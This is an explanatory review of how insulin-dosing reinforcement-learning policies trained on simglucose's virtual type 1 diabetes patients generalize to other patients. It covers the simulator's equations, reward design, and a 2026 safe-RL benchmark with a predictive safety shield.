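# Differences between virtual patients and the generalization of insulin controllers trained in simglucose

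## The thirty virtual patients and how a dosing policy is trained on them

Simglucose is an open-source simulator of type 1 diabetes with thirty virtual patients: ten adults, ten adolescents and ten children. Researchers use it to build and test programs that decide insulin doses. Many of these programs are trained with reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and shifts towards the actions that lead to higher rewards. Training produces a policy, a rule that turns recent glucose and insulin data (and sometimes meal data) into a dose. A policy that works well on one virtual patient often works badly on another, because the same dose affects them differently.

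### Sensor, pump and loop

Type 1 diabetes is an autoimmune disease that damages the pancreatic cells that make insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. The review *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* puts the number of cases worldwide at about 9.5 million in 2025. People with the disease have to take insulin. Too little leads to hyperglycemia (glucose above 180 mg/dL), which over long periods damages the eyes, nerves and kidneys. Too much leads to hypoglycemia (below 70 mg/dL), which can cause coma or death.

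A closed-loop system, or artificial pancreas, automates part of insulin dosing. A sensor under the skin reports glucose every few minutes, an algorithm computes a dose from the readings, and a pump delivers it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control* (Emerson, Guy and McConville, 2022) describes hybrid versions, in which the algorithm adjusts only the basal insulin, the steady background supply. The user still takes a bolus, a larger single dose, for each meal.

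Much of the difficulty comes from delay. The sensor measures glucose in the fluid between cells, which lags behind blood glucose, and its readings are noisy. The pump delivers insulin under the skin, and the insulin takes time to reach the bloodstream. The pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered. A real person who has had too much insulin can eat something sweet, but in many simulation experiments the virtual patient eats only at scheduled meals, so it cannot eat to correct an overdose.

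### Thirteen variables, twenty-six parameters

The equations in simglucose come from research groups at the universities of Virginia and Padova and are known as the UVA/Padova model. In January 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration accepted the groups' simulator as a substitute for animal trials in testing closed-loop algorithms. Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues (2009) give this history in *In Silico Preclinical Trials* and warn that a good result in simulation does not guarantee a good result in people.

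Thirteen numbers describe the state of a virtual patient at any moment. *Model Predictive Control of glucose concentration in subjects with type 1 diabetes* (Magni, Raimondo and colleagues, 2008) lists them with their equations. Three describe a meal: solid food in the stomach, liquid in the stomach, and glucose in the gut. Two describe the body's glucose, one for the blood plasma and the tissues that exchange glucose with it quickly, the other for slower tissues. Four describe insulin: two for insulin under the skin, where the pump delivers it, one for the liver and one for the plasma. Three are delayed signals, which make insulin act some time after its concentration rises. The last is the glucose level under the skin, at the sensor.

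Differential equations move these numbers forward in time. Plasma glucose Gp, for instance, changes at the rate

dGp/dt = EGP + Ra − Uii − E − k1·Gp + k2·Gt

EGP is the glucose that the body produces, chiefly in the liver, and Ra is the glucose arriving from the gut. Uii is the constant consumption by the brain and red blood cells, and E is what the kidneys excrete once glucose passes a threshold. The last two terms are the exchange with the slower tissues, whose glucose is Gt. Insulin affects this equation only indirectly, through the liver and the slower tissues. In the liver, it acts through EGP = max(0, kp1 − kp2·Gp − kp3·Id), where Id is a delayed insulin signal. The slower tissues take up glucose at the rate (Vm0 + Vmx·X)·Gt / (Km + Gt), where X is another delayed insulin signal. So kp3 and Vmx largely determine how strongly a given amount of insulin works once it has arrived. Other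 parameters determine how fast it arrives and how fast the body clears it.

The model has 26 free parameters, and a virtual patient is one fixed set of values for them, with a name such as adult#001. The developers started from 204 healthy people whose glucose and insulin they had followed through a meal. According to Magni and colleagues, the developers then shifted several averages to match diabetes (insulin action a third weaker, for example, and the body's own glucose production 35% higher), kept the spread between individuals, and drew random parameter sets from the resulting distribution. They shifted the averages again for the younger groups. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014) report in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* that they set insulin sensitivity higher in children, and lower in adolescents, than in adults. Kovatchev and colleagues give the mean effect of insulin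 on glucose uptake in the full cohort of 300 virtual patients as 12.58 in children, 3.82 in adults and 3.06 in adolescents (in hundredths of a mg/kg/min per pmol/L).

A virtual patient's parameters stay fixed once they are drawn. Kovatchev and colleagues note that insulin sensitivity could in principle vary over the day, but they left this out because they lacked quantitative knowledge of it. A virtual patient is therefore as sensitive to insulin at midnight as at breakfast, and in the fiftieth simulated week as in the first. The model also omits exercise and illness. Food and sensor noise do vary within one patient, so a policy trained for simulated years on adult#001 is exposed to many different meals, but always with the same physiological parameters.

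*A Type-1 Diabetes simulator implemented in Python for Reinforcement Learning purpose* (Xie, 2018) describes simglucose as a Python implementation of the 2008 version of this simulator, for research use only. It has thirty patients rather than 300, and it lacks what the Virginia and Padova groups added in 2013, such as the hormone glucagon, which raises glucose. It uses the standard reinforcement learning interface, in which the experimenter's code sends a dose and gets back an observation and a reward. The experimenter can train a policy on a single patient by naming that patient, or on a cohort by supplying a list, from which the software picks a patient at random at the start of each episode.

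The observation contains a single number, the sensor glucose. Simglucose also returns other information, including the patient's name and internal state, and the experimenter decides whether to give any of it to the policy. Usually the policy receives none of it, because no real pump would have it.

### How far apart the patients are

Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, list dosing figures for all thirty patients. They take total daily insulin (TDI), the number of units a patient needs in a day, from the simulator. They then use the clinicians' rule CF = 1800/TDI to compute a correction factor (CF), an estimate of how many mg/dL one unit of insulin lowers glucose. The table below groups their figures by age, and each mean is an unweighted average over the ten patients in the group.

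| Cohort | Ages | TDI, lowest to highest (units) | Mean TDI | CF, highest to lowest (mg/dL per unit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 7–12 | 16.02 (child#003) to 40.93 (child#005) | 22.8 | 112.35 to 43.97 |
| Adolescents | 14–19 | 24.08 (adolescent#009) to 63.39 (adolescent#008) | 40.6 | 74.76 to 28.40 |
| Adults | 26–68 | 33.81 (adult#004) to 68.32 (adult#005) | 54.5 | 53.24 to 26.35 |

Adult#005 has the highest daily insulin requirement, more than four times that of child#003, who has the lowest. Age explains only part of this difference. Eight of the ten children need between 16 and 21.5 units, but child#007 and child#005 need 36 and 41, more than adult#004. A policy can therefore face a cohort shift, a difference between the patients it trained on and those it must dose, even within one age group.

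A worked example gives a feeling for the numbers. Suppose glucose stands at 250 mg/dL, no meal is on the way, and the pump delivers two units. The linear dosing rule subtracts two correction factors:

child#003: 250 − 2 × 112.35 ≈ 25 mg/dL

adult#005: 250 − 2 × 26.35 ≈ 197 mg/dL

The adult is still hyperglycemic and could use more insulin. The child is far below 40 mg/dL, the level that Emerson and colleagues call life-threatening. By the same rule, bringing both patients to 144 mg/dL, the target in their experiments, takes about 0.94 units for the child and 4.0 for the adult.

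This calculation uses a rule of thumb, not a simulator run. In the simulator, glucose would fall over hours and not linearly, because as plasma glucose drops, the kp2 term makes the liver release more glucose, and the tissues take up less as their own glucose falls. The child might well not reach 25. The correction factors were also calculated from TDI, not measured by giving a patient one unit and observing the result, so they add no information about the patient beyond TDI. Two patients with equal TDI can still differ in how quickly they absorb insulin or empty their stomachs. Kovatchev and colleagues ran the full simulator on a comparable case, giving three virtual patients the same 5 units before the same 75 grams of carbohydrate. Both glucose and blood insulin curves differed among the three patients.

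### The learning problem

Fox and colleagues divide time into five-minute steps. At each step, the policy takes the last four hours of sensor glucose and delivered insulin (48 values of each) and outputs a dose. The simulator then adds any meal that is due, advances the thirteen variables, and returns a new glucose reading and a reward. The policy receives no announcement of meals, so it has to infer them from rising glucose. Such a problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process. Apart from chance, the next state depends only on the present state and the dose, but the policy receives only noisy and incomplete information about the present state.

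Write θ for a patient's parameters, π for the policy, b_t for glucose at step t and R for the reward. Training on that patient looks for the π that maximizes

J(π, θ) = E[ Σ γ^t · R(b_t) ]

where E is the average over meals and noise, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Fox and colleagues use γ = 0.99. A reward four hours ahead then still has 62% of the weight of an immediate one (0.99^48), enough for the slow effects of insulin to matter.

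The place of θ in this expression is what makes transfer hard. It sits inside the average, because the parameters determine which glucose values follow from which doses. It does not sit in R. Going from one patient to another changes the dynamics and leaves the reward formula exactly as it was, and nothing in the policy's input says that a change has taken place. (The meals change a little too, since Fox and colleagues derive each patient's expected carbohydrate intake from body size and age.)

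The four-hour history contains clues about how sensitive a patient is to insulin. If glucose fell sharply after a small dose, the patient is probably sensitive. But such clues are ambiguous when meals are unannounced, because a smaller fall than expected could mean that the patient is insensitive or that they ate a snack. A policy trained on one patient also gets no reward for telling patients apart, so training gives it no incentive to learn how.

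Fox and colleagues train the policy with an algorithm called soft actor-critic, which uses neural networks in two roles. The critic estimates the total reward that will follow if the policy gives a certain dose in a certain situation. Training shifts the actor, which is the policy itself, towards doses with high estimates, while keeping some randomness in its choices so that it continues to explore. After training, the critic's estimates are as closely fitted to the patient that generated the data as the actor's doses are.

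Other groups make different choices, so a percentage from one study does not mean quite the same thing in another, even for the same virtual patient. Emerson and colleagues give the policy nine glucose readings at half-hour intervals plus estimates of the insulin and carbohydrate still active, let it set only the basal insulin, and train it on recorded data. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Type 1 Diabetes Blood Glucose Control*, Yamagata, O'Kane and colleagues (2020) let their program choose among six bolus sizes. They end an episode when glucose goes below 20 or above 600 mg/dL, while Fox and colleagues set the limits at 10 and 1,000 mg/dL.

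### Time in range and glycemic risk

Two measures of success recur in this literature. Time in range (TIR) is the percentage of time that glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Emerson and colleagues cite clinical targets of more than 70% TIR (more than 60% for people under 25) and less than 4% of the time below 70 mg/dL. TIR is easy to interpret but crude, because a reading of 181 lowers it as much as a reading of 400 or 30.

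Glycemic risk is a score that rises as glucose leaves the safe range, and rises faster on the low side. The version that Fox and colleagues use is the Magni risk function, which Magni and others proposed in 2007:

risk(b) = 10 × (c0 × (ln(b)^c1 − c2))^2

with b in mg/dL, c1 = 0.8353 and c2 = 3.7932. There is a small muddle over c0. Fox and colleagues print 3.35506, and also misplace a bracket. With the bracket where it belongs, their constant gives a risk of about 22 at both 70 and 280 mg/dL, though they state that the value there is 25. Emerson and colleagues print 3.5506, which does give 25, so the longer figure looks like a misprint. Little hangs on it, since the choice multiplies every risk by the same factor of 1.12. The values below use 3.5506.

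The risk function is zero near 139 mg/dL, about 3.5 at 180, and 56 at both 50 and 400. Falling from the lower threshold of 70 to 50 therefore adds as much risk as rising from 280 to 400. Risk and TIR can rank two patients in opposite order. A patient whose glucose stays at 185 all day has a TIR of zero but a risk of only about 4, while one who spends half the day at 139 and half at a dangerous 50 has a TIR of 50% and an average risk of 28.

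For training, Fox and colleagues set the reward to minus the risk. They also tried rewards based on TIR and distance from a target value, but found that risk led to less hypoglycemia. Because the risk-based reward is never positive, a policy can minimize its total penalty by driving glucose to a lethal level as soon as possible, which ends the episode. To remove that incentive, they added a termination penalty of −100,000 when glucose leaves the limits of 10 and 1,000 mg/dL.

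Simglucose's default reward is the drop in risk from one step to the next, risk[t−1] − risk[t]. Over an endless episode, the discounted sum of these drops equals a constant minus (1 − γ) times the discounted sum of the risks, so both rewards favour the same policies if they use the same risk function. They differ when an episode ends early, and can therefore need different safeguards. Under the default reward, stopping at some level of risk scores the same as staying at that level forever, so a policy gains nothing from the virtual patient dying early.

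These are all proxy rewards, because the policy trains on them in place of what its designers want, which is a healthy patient. The true reward is the measure the designers use to judge the finished policy. It may be TIR, time in hypoglycemia, or risk again, measured over new test days.

At 250 mg/dL the risk is about 18. By the linear rule, two units of insulin lower it to about 6 in adult#005 but raise it to about 160 in child#003. The same formula ranks both outcomes sensibly. A policy trained on the adult would correctly learn that two units is a good dose at 250 mg/dL, but it would then give the child the same dose.

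### What can break on a new patient

In that example, the most obvious problem is the scale of the doses. The policy may respond to a high reading at the right moment but give four times too much insulin, because its output is scaled for a larger or less insulin-sensitive body. This problem is the easiest to fix, at least in part. Fox and colleagues and Yamagata and colleagues both base the available doses on the patient's basal rate, so the same network output gives a child less insulin than an adult.

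A policy trained on one patient learns how long insulin takes to act in that patient, how steeply a meal raises glucose, and how far glucose keeps falling once it starts to drop. These depend on absorption, stomach emptying and clearance, which all differ between patients, and scaling cannot correct for those differences. A policy with the right scale but the wrong timing can deliver a second dose before the first has taken effect, or respond to a new patient's ordinary breakfast as if it were a much larger meal. Further training on the new patient is the natural remedy, because the new data correct what the policy learned from the first.

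A policy can also fail because its reward does not match the designers' aim. Designers adjust the reward until the behaviour that earns the most on the patients they have is the behaviour they want. On a patient with other dynamics, a different behaviour may earn the most. For instance, a termination penalty shapes training only if the patient's glucose can reach the limit that triggers it. More training does not fix this kind of failure and may make the behaviour worse, since a more capable policy finds the unwanted optimum more reliably.

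Experiments can often distinguish these causes. If rescaling the doses restores good control, the scale was the problem. If control returns only after retraining on the new patient with the same reward, the policy's expectations were probably wrong. If a freshly trained policy earns a high proxy reward but the patient still spends the day hyperglycemic, the reward is the likely cause.

A policy may also do worse on a new patient simply because that patient is harder to control. Emerson and colleagues tuned a conventional controller separately for each of the thirty patients, with meal boluses from a standard formula, so no transfer was involved. Its mean TIR was 65.8% in adults, 60.6% in adolescents and 54.2% in children. They attributed the gap mostly to insulin sensitivity, because a small dosing error causes a large glucose error in a sensitive patient. A policy that loses eleven or twelve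 points of TIR when transferred from adults to children has therefore lost about as much as this controller did with individual tuning.

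## Trained on one patient, tested on nine others: the 2026 safety benchmark

Some reinforcement-learning algorithms search for the policy that earns the most reward while staying within a safety limit. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tested whether diabetes policies trained this way stay safe on new patients. The study trained each of eight such algorithms on a single virtual patient per age group, then ran the resulting policies on the nine others in that group. Seven of the eight controlled the training patient well and the unseen patients noticeably worse. It is less clear how much of the drop comes from the change of patients, because the nine others may be harder to treat.

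### A new simulator around the same patients

Kwon and colleagues took the thirty patients from simglucose but wrote their own simulator, still based on the UVA/Padova equations. It has eighteen state variables instead of thirteen. The additions cover exercise and the body's own insulin production, and metabolism follows a daily rhythm. The simulator also handles type 2 diabetes, in which the body still makes some insulin but responds to it weakly. The type 2 patients come in two versions, one with a pump and one without.

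Kwon and colleagues also changed the type 1 patients. They doubled the carbohydrate absorption rate and cut the glucose distribution volume by 35%, so that meals cause sharper glucose swings. They lowered Vmx, the parameter for insulin's effect on the tissues, then readjusted it so that each patient's glucose stays steady without meals. Their adult #01 is therefore not quite the same as simglucose's adult#001, and a TIR from this benchmark is not comparable with one from simglucose.

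The policy's task is also different. The simulator sets basal insulin from body weight and delivers it automatically. Every five minutes the policy recommends a bolus and an amount of carbohydrate, either of which can be zero. Its input is fourteen numbers, including the sensor glucose, the bolus insulin still active, and the time and size of the next scheduled meal. This is easier than the problem Fox and colleagues set, where the policy had to infer meals from rising glucose and could not recommend carbohydrate after an overdose.

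The simulator then checks each recommendation against a set of rules. It rejects boluses when the sensor reads below 70 mg/dL and meals when the sensor reads above 200. It requires at least an hour between boluses and allows at most eight a day. The virtual patient can also ignore recommendations, but in the main experiments it always follows them.

The policy expresses each bolus as a fraction of a maximum that differs from patient to patient. This at least partly prevents the crudest transfer failure, which is giving a child an adult's dose. Any remaining performance gap must come from finer differences, such as how fast patients absorb insulin, or from a maximum that tracks insulin sensitivity poorly.

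### A limit on expected cost

Constrained training adds a second running total to the usual one. At each step the simulator returns a reward R and a cost C, and training looks for the policy π that solves

maximize E[ Σ γ^t · R_t ] subject to E[ Σ γ^t · C_t ] ≤ d

where d is the cost limit. The reward in this benchmark is mainly the amount by which an action lowers the predicted risk over the next two hours, compared with doing nothing. The cost is a penalty for glucose outside the range from 70 to 180 mg/dL. It grows faster below 54 and above 250, and includes smaller charges for rapid changes.

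A common way to solve such a problem is to train on the reward minus λ times the cost, where λ is a weight that the algorithm adjusts during training. λ rises when the average cost exceeds d, which makes the policy more cautious, and falls when the cost is below d, which makes reward count for more. Three of the eight algorithms, PPO-Lag, TRPO-Lag and RCPO, work this way. CPO instead builds the limit into each policy update. PCPO first improves the reward and then moves the policy back to the nearest one that respects the limit, while CRPO alternates between raising reward and cutting cost. The other two algorithms are FOCOPS and CUP.

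All eight estimate the expected cost from episodes on the training patient. Let J_C(π, θ) be the expected cost of policy π on a patient with parameters θ, and let θ₁ be the training patient's parameters. Successful training gives J_C(π, θ₁) ≤ d. It gives no bound on J_C(π, θ₂) for another patient with parameters θ₂, because that patient's data was not used in the estimate. Even for θ₁, the bound applies to an average, so a policy can satisfy it and still produce an occasional dangerous day. Baldisseri, Lops and colleagues use the λ method for insulin in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Type 1 Diabetes* and describe it as satisfying constraints in expectation.

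The problem is not special to diabetes. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2020) named it "constrained model misspecification" and proposed bringing variation in the environment into training. Sun, He and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, gave an algorithm with guarantees for the worst case. More recently, Zubia et al., in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, first made a policy robust in a controlled environment and then proved, under what they call a mild assumption, that it transfers safely to an environment with different dynamics. In the simplest robust formulation, the constraint becomes

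J_C(π, θ) ≤ d for every θ in a set U

so the guarantee reaches as far as U does. Insulin makes a large U expensive. One unit lowers glucose about four times as far in child#003 as in adult#005, by the correction factors, and a policy that must be safe for both without telling them apart would leave the adult hyperglycemic. Scaling doses to the patient reduces this cost but cannot remove it.

There is a further difficulty with the limit that Kwon and colleagues chose. They set d to 100 for a one-day episode of 288 steps. By their formula, a patient whose glucose sits at 229 mg/dL all day costs

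288 × 0.35 × (229 − 180)/50 ≈ 99

and is within the limit, with a TIR of zero. A patient who spends a quarter of the day at 50 mg/dL and the rest in range costs about 86, plus small charges for rapid changes. (Neither sum includes discounting, which would lower both.) So a policy can satisfy the constraint while controlling glucose very badly. Good control of the training patient probably owes more to the reward than to the limit.

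Kwon and colleagues instead judge the policies by two clinical targets, a TIR above 80% and a risk index below 5. They do not report the cost on unseen patients, so their results show whether clinical quality carries over, which is more useful to know, but not whether the policies met the formal constraint.

### The drop on unseen patients

Kwon and colleagues trained a separate policy for each combination of age group (children, adolescents and adults) and diabetes type, which makes nine policies per algorithm, and repeated everything with three random seeds. They trained each policy on patient #01 for five million steps, about 47 simulated years, and tested it zero-shot, without further training, on patients #02 to #10. The table gives the mean scores.

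| Algorithm | TIR, training patient (%) | TIR, unseen patients (%) | Change in TIR (points) | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, unseen patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.28 | 76.73 | −10.55 | 4.09 | 5.72 |
| CUP | 89.36 | 77.70 | −11.66 | 3.27 | 5.88 |
| FOCOPS | 88.08 | 75.42 | −12.66 | 3.50 | 6.27 |
| CRPO | 84.94 | 74.50 | −10.45 | 4.12 | 6.14 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.29 | 75.20 | −10.09 | 4.07 | 6.23 |
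| RCPO | 82.98 | 74.09 | −8.89 | 4.70 | 6.40 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.79 | 74.43 | −8.37 | 4.80 | 6.60 |
| PCPO | 36.74 | 38.75 | +2.01 | 20.34 | 19.97 |

The risk index uses an older formula than the Magni function that Fox and colleagues use. It assigns the same risk to both ends of the range, about 7.7 at 70 and 180 mg/dL, and is zero near 112 mg/dL. Risk values from the two formulas cannot be compared.

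Every algorithm except PCPO meets both targets on the training patient and misses both on the unseen ones. TIR drops by an average of 10.4 points. The evidence for this drop is stronger for some algorithms than for others. The FOCOPS scores have a standard deviation below half a point, while the RCPO scores on the training patient alone have a standard deviation of six points, not far below RCPO's 8.9-point drop. PCPO failed to learn the task, so its figures can't be used to assess transfer.

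In their appendix, Kwon and colleagues break down the same policies' scores on patients #02 to #10 by type of diabetes. These figures should agree with the earlier ones but do not. Averaged over the three types, PPO-Lag scores 78.8% on unseen patients rather than 75.2%, and CPO scores just under 80% rather than 76.7%. With the appendix figures, the seven algorithms lose between 5 and 11.5 points, or 8 on average. All seven still miss both targets, though CPO does so only narrowly. The gap appears in both sets of figures, but its size is uncertain by a couple of points.

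When the results are split by diabetes type, five of the 21 combinations of a competent algorithm and a type meet both targets on unseen patients without any help. One of the five is CPO in type 1, with a TIR of 81.7% and a risk index of 4.8.

In type 1 diabetes, the errors on unseen patients are mostly hypoglycemic, which is the more dangerous kind. PPO-Lag has a rate of 13.3% for hypoglycemic events and 2.0% for hyperglycemic ones, and the other six competent algorithms also have more hypoglycemic than hyperglycemic events. These rates and time in range do not add up to 100%, so the rates are not shares of time and cannot be compared with the clinical limit of 4% of time below 70 mg/dL. Without the same breakdown for the training patient, it is unclear whether the change of patient caused the hypoglycemia or the policies already tended to cause it.

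Kwon and colleagues trained separate policies for children, adolescents and adults, but they average the control results over all three groups. The benchmark therefore cannot show whether a policy trained on one child loses more performance on other children than a policy trained on one adult loses on other adults. The children's greater insulin sensitivity suggests that the loss would be larger among children.

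### Harder patients or a poor fit

A buildup of errors over longer test episodes does not explain the gap. Training episodes lasted one day and test episodes seven, but Kwon and colleagues mention in their appendix that they also scored the training patient over seven days. Both columns of the table therefore cover the same length of time, and the policies performed well over the longer episodes on the patient they were trained on.

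The difficulty of the patients is a more serious confounder. Let S(i, j) be the TIR of a policy trained on patient i and tested on patient j. The benchmark measures S(1, 1) minus the average of S(1, j) over the nine others. That difference splits into two parts:

S(1, 1) − mean S(1, j) = [S(1, 1) − mean S(j, j)] + [mean S(j, j) − mean S(1, j)]

The first bracket compares patients who each have their own policy, so it measures how much easier patient #01 is to control. Only the second bracket measures the loss from using another patient's policy. Separating the two requires S(j, j), the score of a policy trained and tested on patient j, but Kwon and colleagues did not train those policies.

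The first bracket could be large. In 2020, Fox and colleagues trained a policy for each of the thirty patients, and the control they could attain varied considerably between patients. Kwon and colleagues test each policy within its own age group, so differences between children and adults do not contribute to the bracket. But each type of diabetes has only three training patients, one per age group, and if two of them happen to be easy to control, the results throughout the table would shift.

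PCPO's useless policies scored two points higher on the unseen patients than on the training patient. This is weak evidence against the unseen patients being harder for every policy, because the scores of a policy that leaves glucose out of range most of the time may be a poor guide to how well a good policy could do.

The shield, a safety filter that Kwon and colleagues added to the trained policies, provides better evidence. With it, CPO reached a TIR of 85.5% on unseen type 1 patients and 95.1% on unseen type 2 patients with a pump. Those patients can evidently be controlled to that level, so the patients themselves did not limit CPO to 77%. But the shield might also have improved the training patient's score, and Kwon and colleagues don't report a shielded score for that patient. The training patient and the unseen patients could therefore still differ in how hard they are to control.

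These figures are weak evidence, but they favour a real transfer loss of unknown size over a difference in difficulty alone. The missing runs are feasible. The benchmark already required 216 training runs (eight algorithms, nine policies, three seeds), and training one algorithm on each of the other 27 type 1 patients, again with three seeds, would take 81 more. Testing each of those policies on every patient in its age group would also show how much the result depends on the choice of patient #01.

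The comparison also lacks a plain reinforcement-learning policy, trained without a cost limit. Such a policy might lose as much TIR on new patients, or more. The table shows that constrained training does not prevent the loss, but it doesn't show whether constrained training reduces it.

### Checking doses before delivery

A designer can adapt the policy to a new patient. Meta-learning is one way to do this, but Kwon and colleagues object that it often needs a lot of interaction and can break safety limits while it adapts. In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025) keep the policy's parameters fixed after training and let it adapt through a growing record of its interactions, subject to a cost constraint. The shield filters the policy's recommendations without adapting the policy.

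The shield depends on a glucose predictor, which works in four steps:

1. A neural network condenses the patient's recent glucose, insulin, carbohydrate and meal data into a starting state.
2. Several learned differential equations run forward from that state, and each produces a candidate curve of glucose changes over the next two hours.
3. The predictor takes stretches of the patient's earlier data, where the outcome is already known, and finds the weighted mix of curves that fits them best. This is a least-squares fit with a small penalty on large weights, so it needs no retraining.
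4. It applies those weights to the current curves and adds the resulting changes to the latest reading.

At each five-minute step, the shield first checks the current glucose. Below 60 mg/dL, it pushes the policy towards rescue carbohydrate and away from insulin without using the predictor. Between 60 and 80, it suspends the forecasts because small forecast errors in that range had led to needless corrections. At 80 or above, it takes the few boluses to which the policy gives the highest probabilities, pairs each with every possible meal size, and forecasts glucose for each pair. It flags a pair if the forecast falls below 80 or rises above an upper threshold somewhat under 180.

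When the shield flags an action, it multiplies the action's weight by e^β, with β set to −5, −10 or −15, and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to one. A flagged action therefore becomes less likely but remains possible. Suppose the policy gives a 70% chance to three units and 30% to one unit, and the shield flags the three units. With β = −5, their chance drops to about 1.5%. But if the policy had given the three units a 99.9% chance, the same penalty would only reduce it to about 87%. A mild shield can thus have little effect on a policy that strongly favors a bad action, which fits the PCPO result, where the shield hardly helped.

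The next table gives the change in TIR, in percentage points, when Kwon and colleagues added the shield on unseen patients.

| Algorithm | Type 1 | Type 2 with pump | Type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | +4.70 | +13.54 | +5.17 |
| CUP | −0.22 | +4.22 | +3.66 |
| FOCOPS | +3.07 | +3.48 | +5.44 |
| CRPO | +7.83 | +7.96 | +11.80 |
| PPO-Lag | +8.05 | +14.15 | +4.46 |
| RCPO | +6.90 | +12.73 | +0.93 |
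| TRPO-Lag | +5.79 | +4.13 | +0.67 |
| PCPO | −0.14 | +2.00 | +2.92 |
| Mean of all eight | +4.5 | +7.8 | +4.4 |

The paper's abstract reports gains of 13 to 14 points, which PPO-Lag and CPO achieved in type 2 diabetes with a pump. For type 1, Kwon and colleagues state an average gain of 6.1 points, but their figures give that average only if CUP and PCPO, the two algorithms that lost slightly, are left out. The average over all eight is 4.5 points, which is still a substantial improvement. In type 1, six of the seven competent algorithms meet both clinical targets on unseen patients with the shield.

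The larger gains in type 2 do not justify Kwon and colleagues' conclusion that the shield matters more the further a test patient is from the training patient. The type 2 policies were trained on a type 2 patient, so type 2 was not a new condition for them. The gains for type 2 patients without a pump are also no larger than those in type 1. The argument would work only if type 2 patients with a pump differed more from one another than patients in the other groups do.

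A simpler shield, with fixed rules like those in commercial pumps, did worse. One rule, for example, blocks boluses when glucose is below 100 mg/dL and falling. On type 1 patients, the shield cut PPO-Lag's hypoglycemic events from 13.3% to 3.5% but raised hyperglycemic events from 2.0% to 14.2%, and TIR fell from 78.7% to 73.2%. Another rule forces a correction only when glucose is above 250 mg/dL and less than two units of insulin are still active. Two units is a lot for a small child but a modest amount for most adults, so a cohort shift can hurt a fixed rule as well as a learned policy.

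The predictive shield still worked reasonably well when patients ignored some of the advice. When they accepted half of the recommendations instead of all of them, the TIR of PPO-Lag with the shield fell from 84.4% to 80.7%, averaged over the types of diabetes, and that of CRPO fell from 86.2% to 76.5%. These scores are somewhat inflated, because Kwon and colleagues picked the value of β that gave the highest TIR for each algorithm and compliance level. The shield's forecasts also lengthened the evaluation from about ten seconds to five to seven minutes for the competent algorithms, though this may not matter much with five minutes between real decisions.

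### A guarantee that depends on the forecast

Kwon and colleagues assume that, with probability at least 1 − α, the shield's predictor never overestimates glucose by more than ε during the next two hours. They prove that if the shield's lower threshold is 70 + ε, then for any action that passes the check, glucose stays at or above 70 for those two hours with probability at least 1 − α.

The proof is that if the forecast never drops below 70 + ε and never exceeds the true value by more than ε, the true value never drops below 70. A matching result holds for hyperglycemia, with a threshold of 180 − ε.

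The theorem covers only actions that the shield has checked and passed. Flagged actions still have some chance of being chosen, and the shield doesn't check boluses outside the few that the policy ranks highest. The theorem also applies to a single decision, but a week has 2,016 of them, so a small α for each can add up to a considerable chance of at least one failure.

The main condition is that the predictor be reliable for the patient being treated. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge in their conference slides that the strength of the check depends on well-calibrated forecasts. Under the theorem, cohort shift therefore becomes a problem for the predictor rather than the policy. If the predictor learned how fast insulin acts in one group of patients and the new patient is outside that group, the proof does not limit the error.

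For two-hour forecasts, Kwon and colleagues give a headline mean error of 2.8 mg/dL and a root-mean-square error of 4.4 mg/dL. They chose a margin of 10 mg/dL, roughly twice the root-mean-square error. Elsewhere in the appendix, they report much larger errors on what they call the unseen test set. In type 1 diabetes, the mean error is 30.0 mg/dL for children, 16.3 for adolescents and 12.8 for adults. In type 2, it is 19 to 20 mg/dL for children and between 8 and 9 for adolescents and adults.

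A margin of 10 mg/dL is too small for errors of that size. The root-mean-square error is never below the mean error, so under the rule of twice the root-mean-square error, the margin would be at least 25 mg/dL for type 1 adults. The shield would then accept only forecasts between about 96 and 154. For type 1 children, the margin would be at least 60, which would put the lower threshold at 130 or above and the upper one at 120 or below, so the shield would reject every forecast. The theorem still holds with the margin used, but α for these children may be so large that the guarantee is very weak.

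The measured gains in TIR do not depend on the theorem, because a forecast can be off by 30 mg/dL and still rank three units of insulin as riskier than one. Fitting the predictor to the individual patient also seems to add little. When Kwon and colleagues replaced each patient's weights with the average weights for that type of diabetes, the prediction error in type 1 rose by only 2 to 4%. They did not run the shield with the average weights, so the effect on glucose control is unknown.

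It is also unclear whether the predictor was trained on data from the test patients. Kwon and colleagues trained it on 15 simulated days for each age group and evaluated it on 5 further days. They split the data by day, not by patient, and do not specify which patients supplied the training days. If patients #02 to #10 were among them, the shield's predictor had already been trained on data from patients that were new to the policy, and part of the gain came from data that a new patient could not have provided. The much larger errors on the unseen test set could be explained if that set held new patients and the headline figure came from familiar ones, but this is a guess. Training the predictor on patient #01 alone and repeating the shielded runs would show whether the gain depends on earlier data from the test patients.

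## Thirty patients, thirty policies: the 2020 Michigan study

In 2020, Fox and colleagues at the University of Michigan trained a separate policy for each of the thirty virtual patients in simglucose and tested it on that same patient. Many later studies do the same. The Michigan results correspond to the scores S(j, j) that Kwon and colleagues lacked, but they are for simglucose's original patients and a different dosing task.

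### One recipe for every patient

Fox and colleagues used the same algorithm, network design and reward formula for all thirty patients. Only the patient and that patient's meals and dose scale changed. Each policy receives four hours of glucose and insulin data but no meal announcements, and its reward is the negative of the Magni risk.

The actor and the critic are both recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network processes the 48 time steps in order and updates an internal summary at each one, so its output can depend on how glucose reached its present level. Soft actor-critic then trains the policy on the reward plus a bonus for randomness:

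J(π) = Σ E[ R(b_t) + α · H(π(·|s_t)) ]

Here s_t is the four-hour history, and H is the entropy of the policy's distribution over doses, which grows as the probability spreads over more doses. The algorithm adjusts the weight α during training. In testing, Fox and colleagues removed the randomness and used the centre of the distribution.

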